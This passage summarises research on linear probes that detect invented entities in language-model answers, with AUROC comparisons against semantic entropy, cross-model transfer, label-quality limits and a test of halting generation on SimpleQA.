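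Obeso and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and label the entities in long answers as supported or unsupported. They then trained a linear probe on activations near the end of the model to predict these labels. An entity gets the score of its highest-scoring token, because an error may appear in only one token, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". They also tested a stronger version that makes small changes to the model's weights during training.

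The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers. The last column gives the share of invented entities that each method detects when it falsely flags 10 percent of supported ones.

| Method | AUROC | Invented entities caught |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

The linear probe does much better than semantic entropy here, unlike in Brzezinka's comparison. Later tokens may not account for the whole improvement, because the probes were also trained directly on invented entities and the answers contain many claims. On short trivia questions, the linear probe was better than token prediction entropy in the 70B model (0.95 against 0.84), but slightly worse in Llama 3.1 8B (0.92 against 0.94).

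Probes also worked on text from other models, with AUROCs typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those for text from the probe's own model. A probe can therefore detect an invented citation without access to the activations of the model that generated it. Some of this success may come from how plausible the text looks rather than from a signal specific to the generating model's knowledge.

The labels limit how precisely anyone can measure these probes. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84 percent of 50 entities. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labeling procedure found 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities.

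Waiting until the model answers doesn't solve the problem of familiar entities either. If a model writes that Obama was born in Chicago, both Obama and Chicago are real, but the relation between them is wrong. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't designed to catch such errors, although their labels sometimes cover a longer phrase that contains one.

Obeso and colleagues also tested whether the probes could stop a wrong answer while the model was writing it. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80 percent of the questions and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. Halting the answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold made the remaining answers more accurate. But reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers, which they consider too many for practical use.
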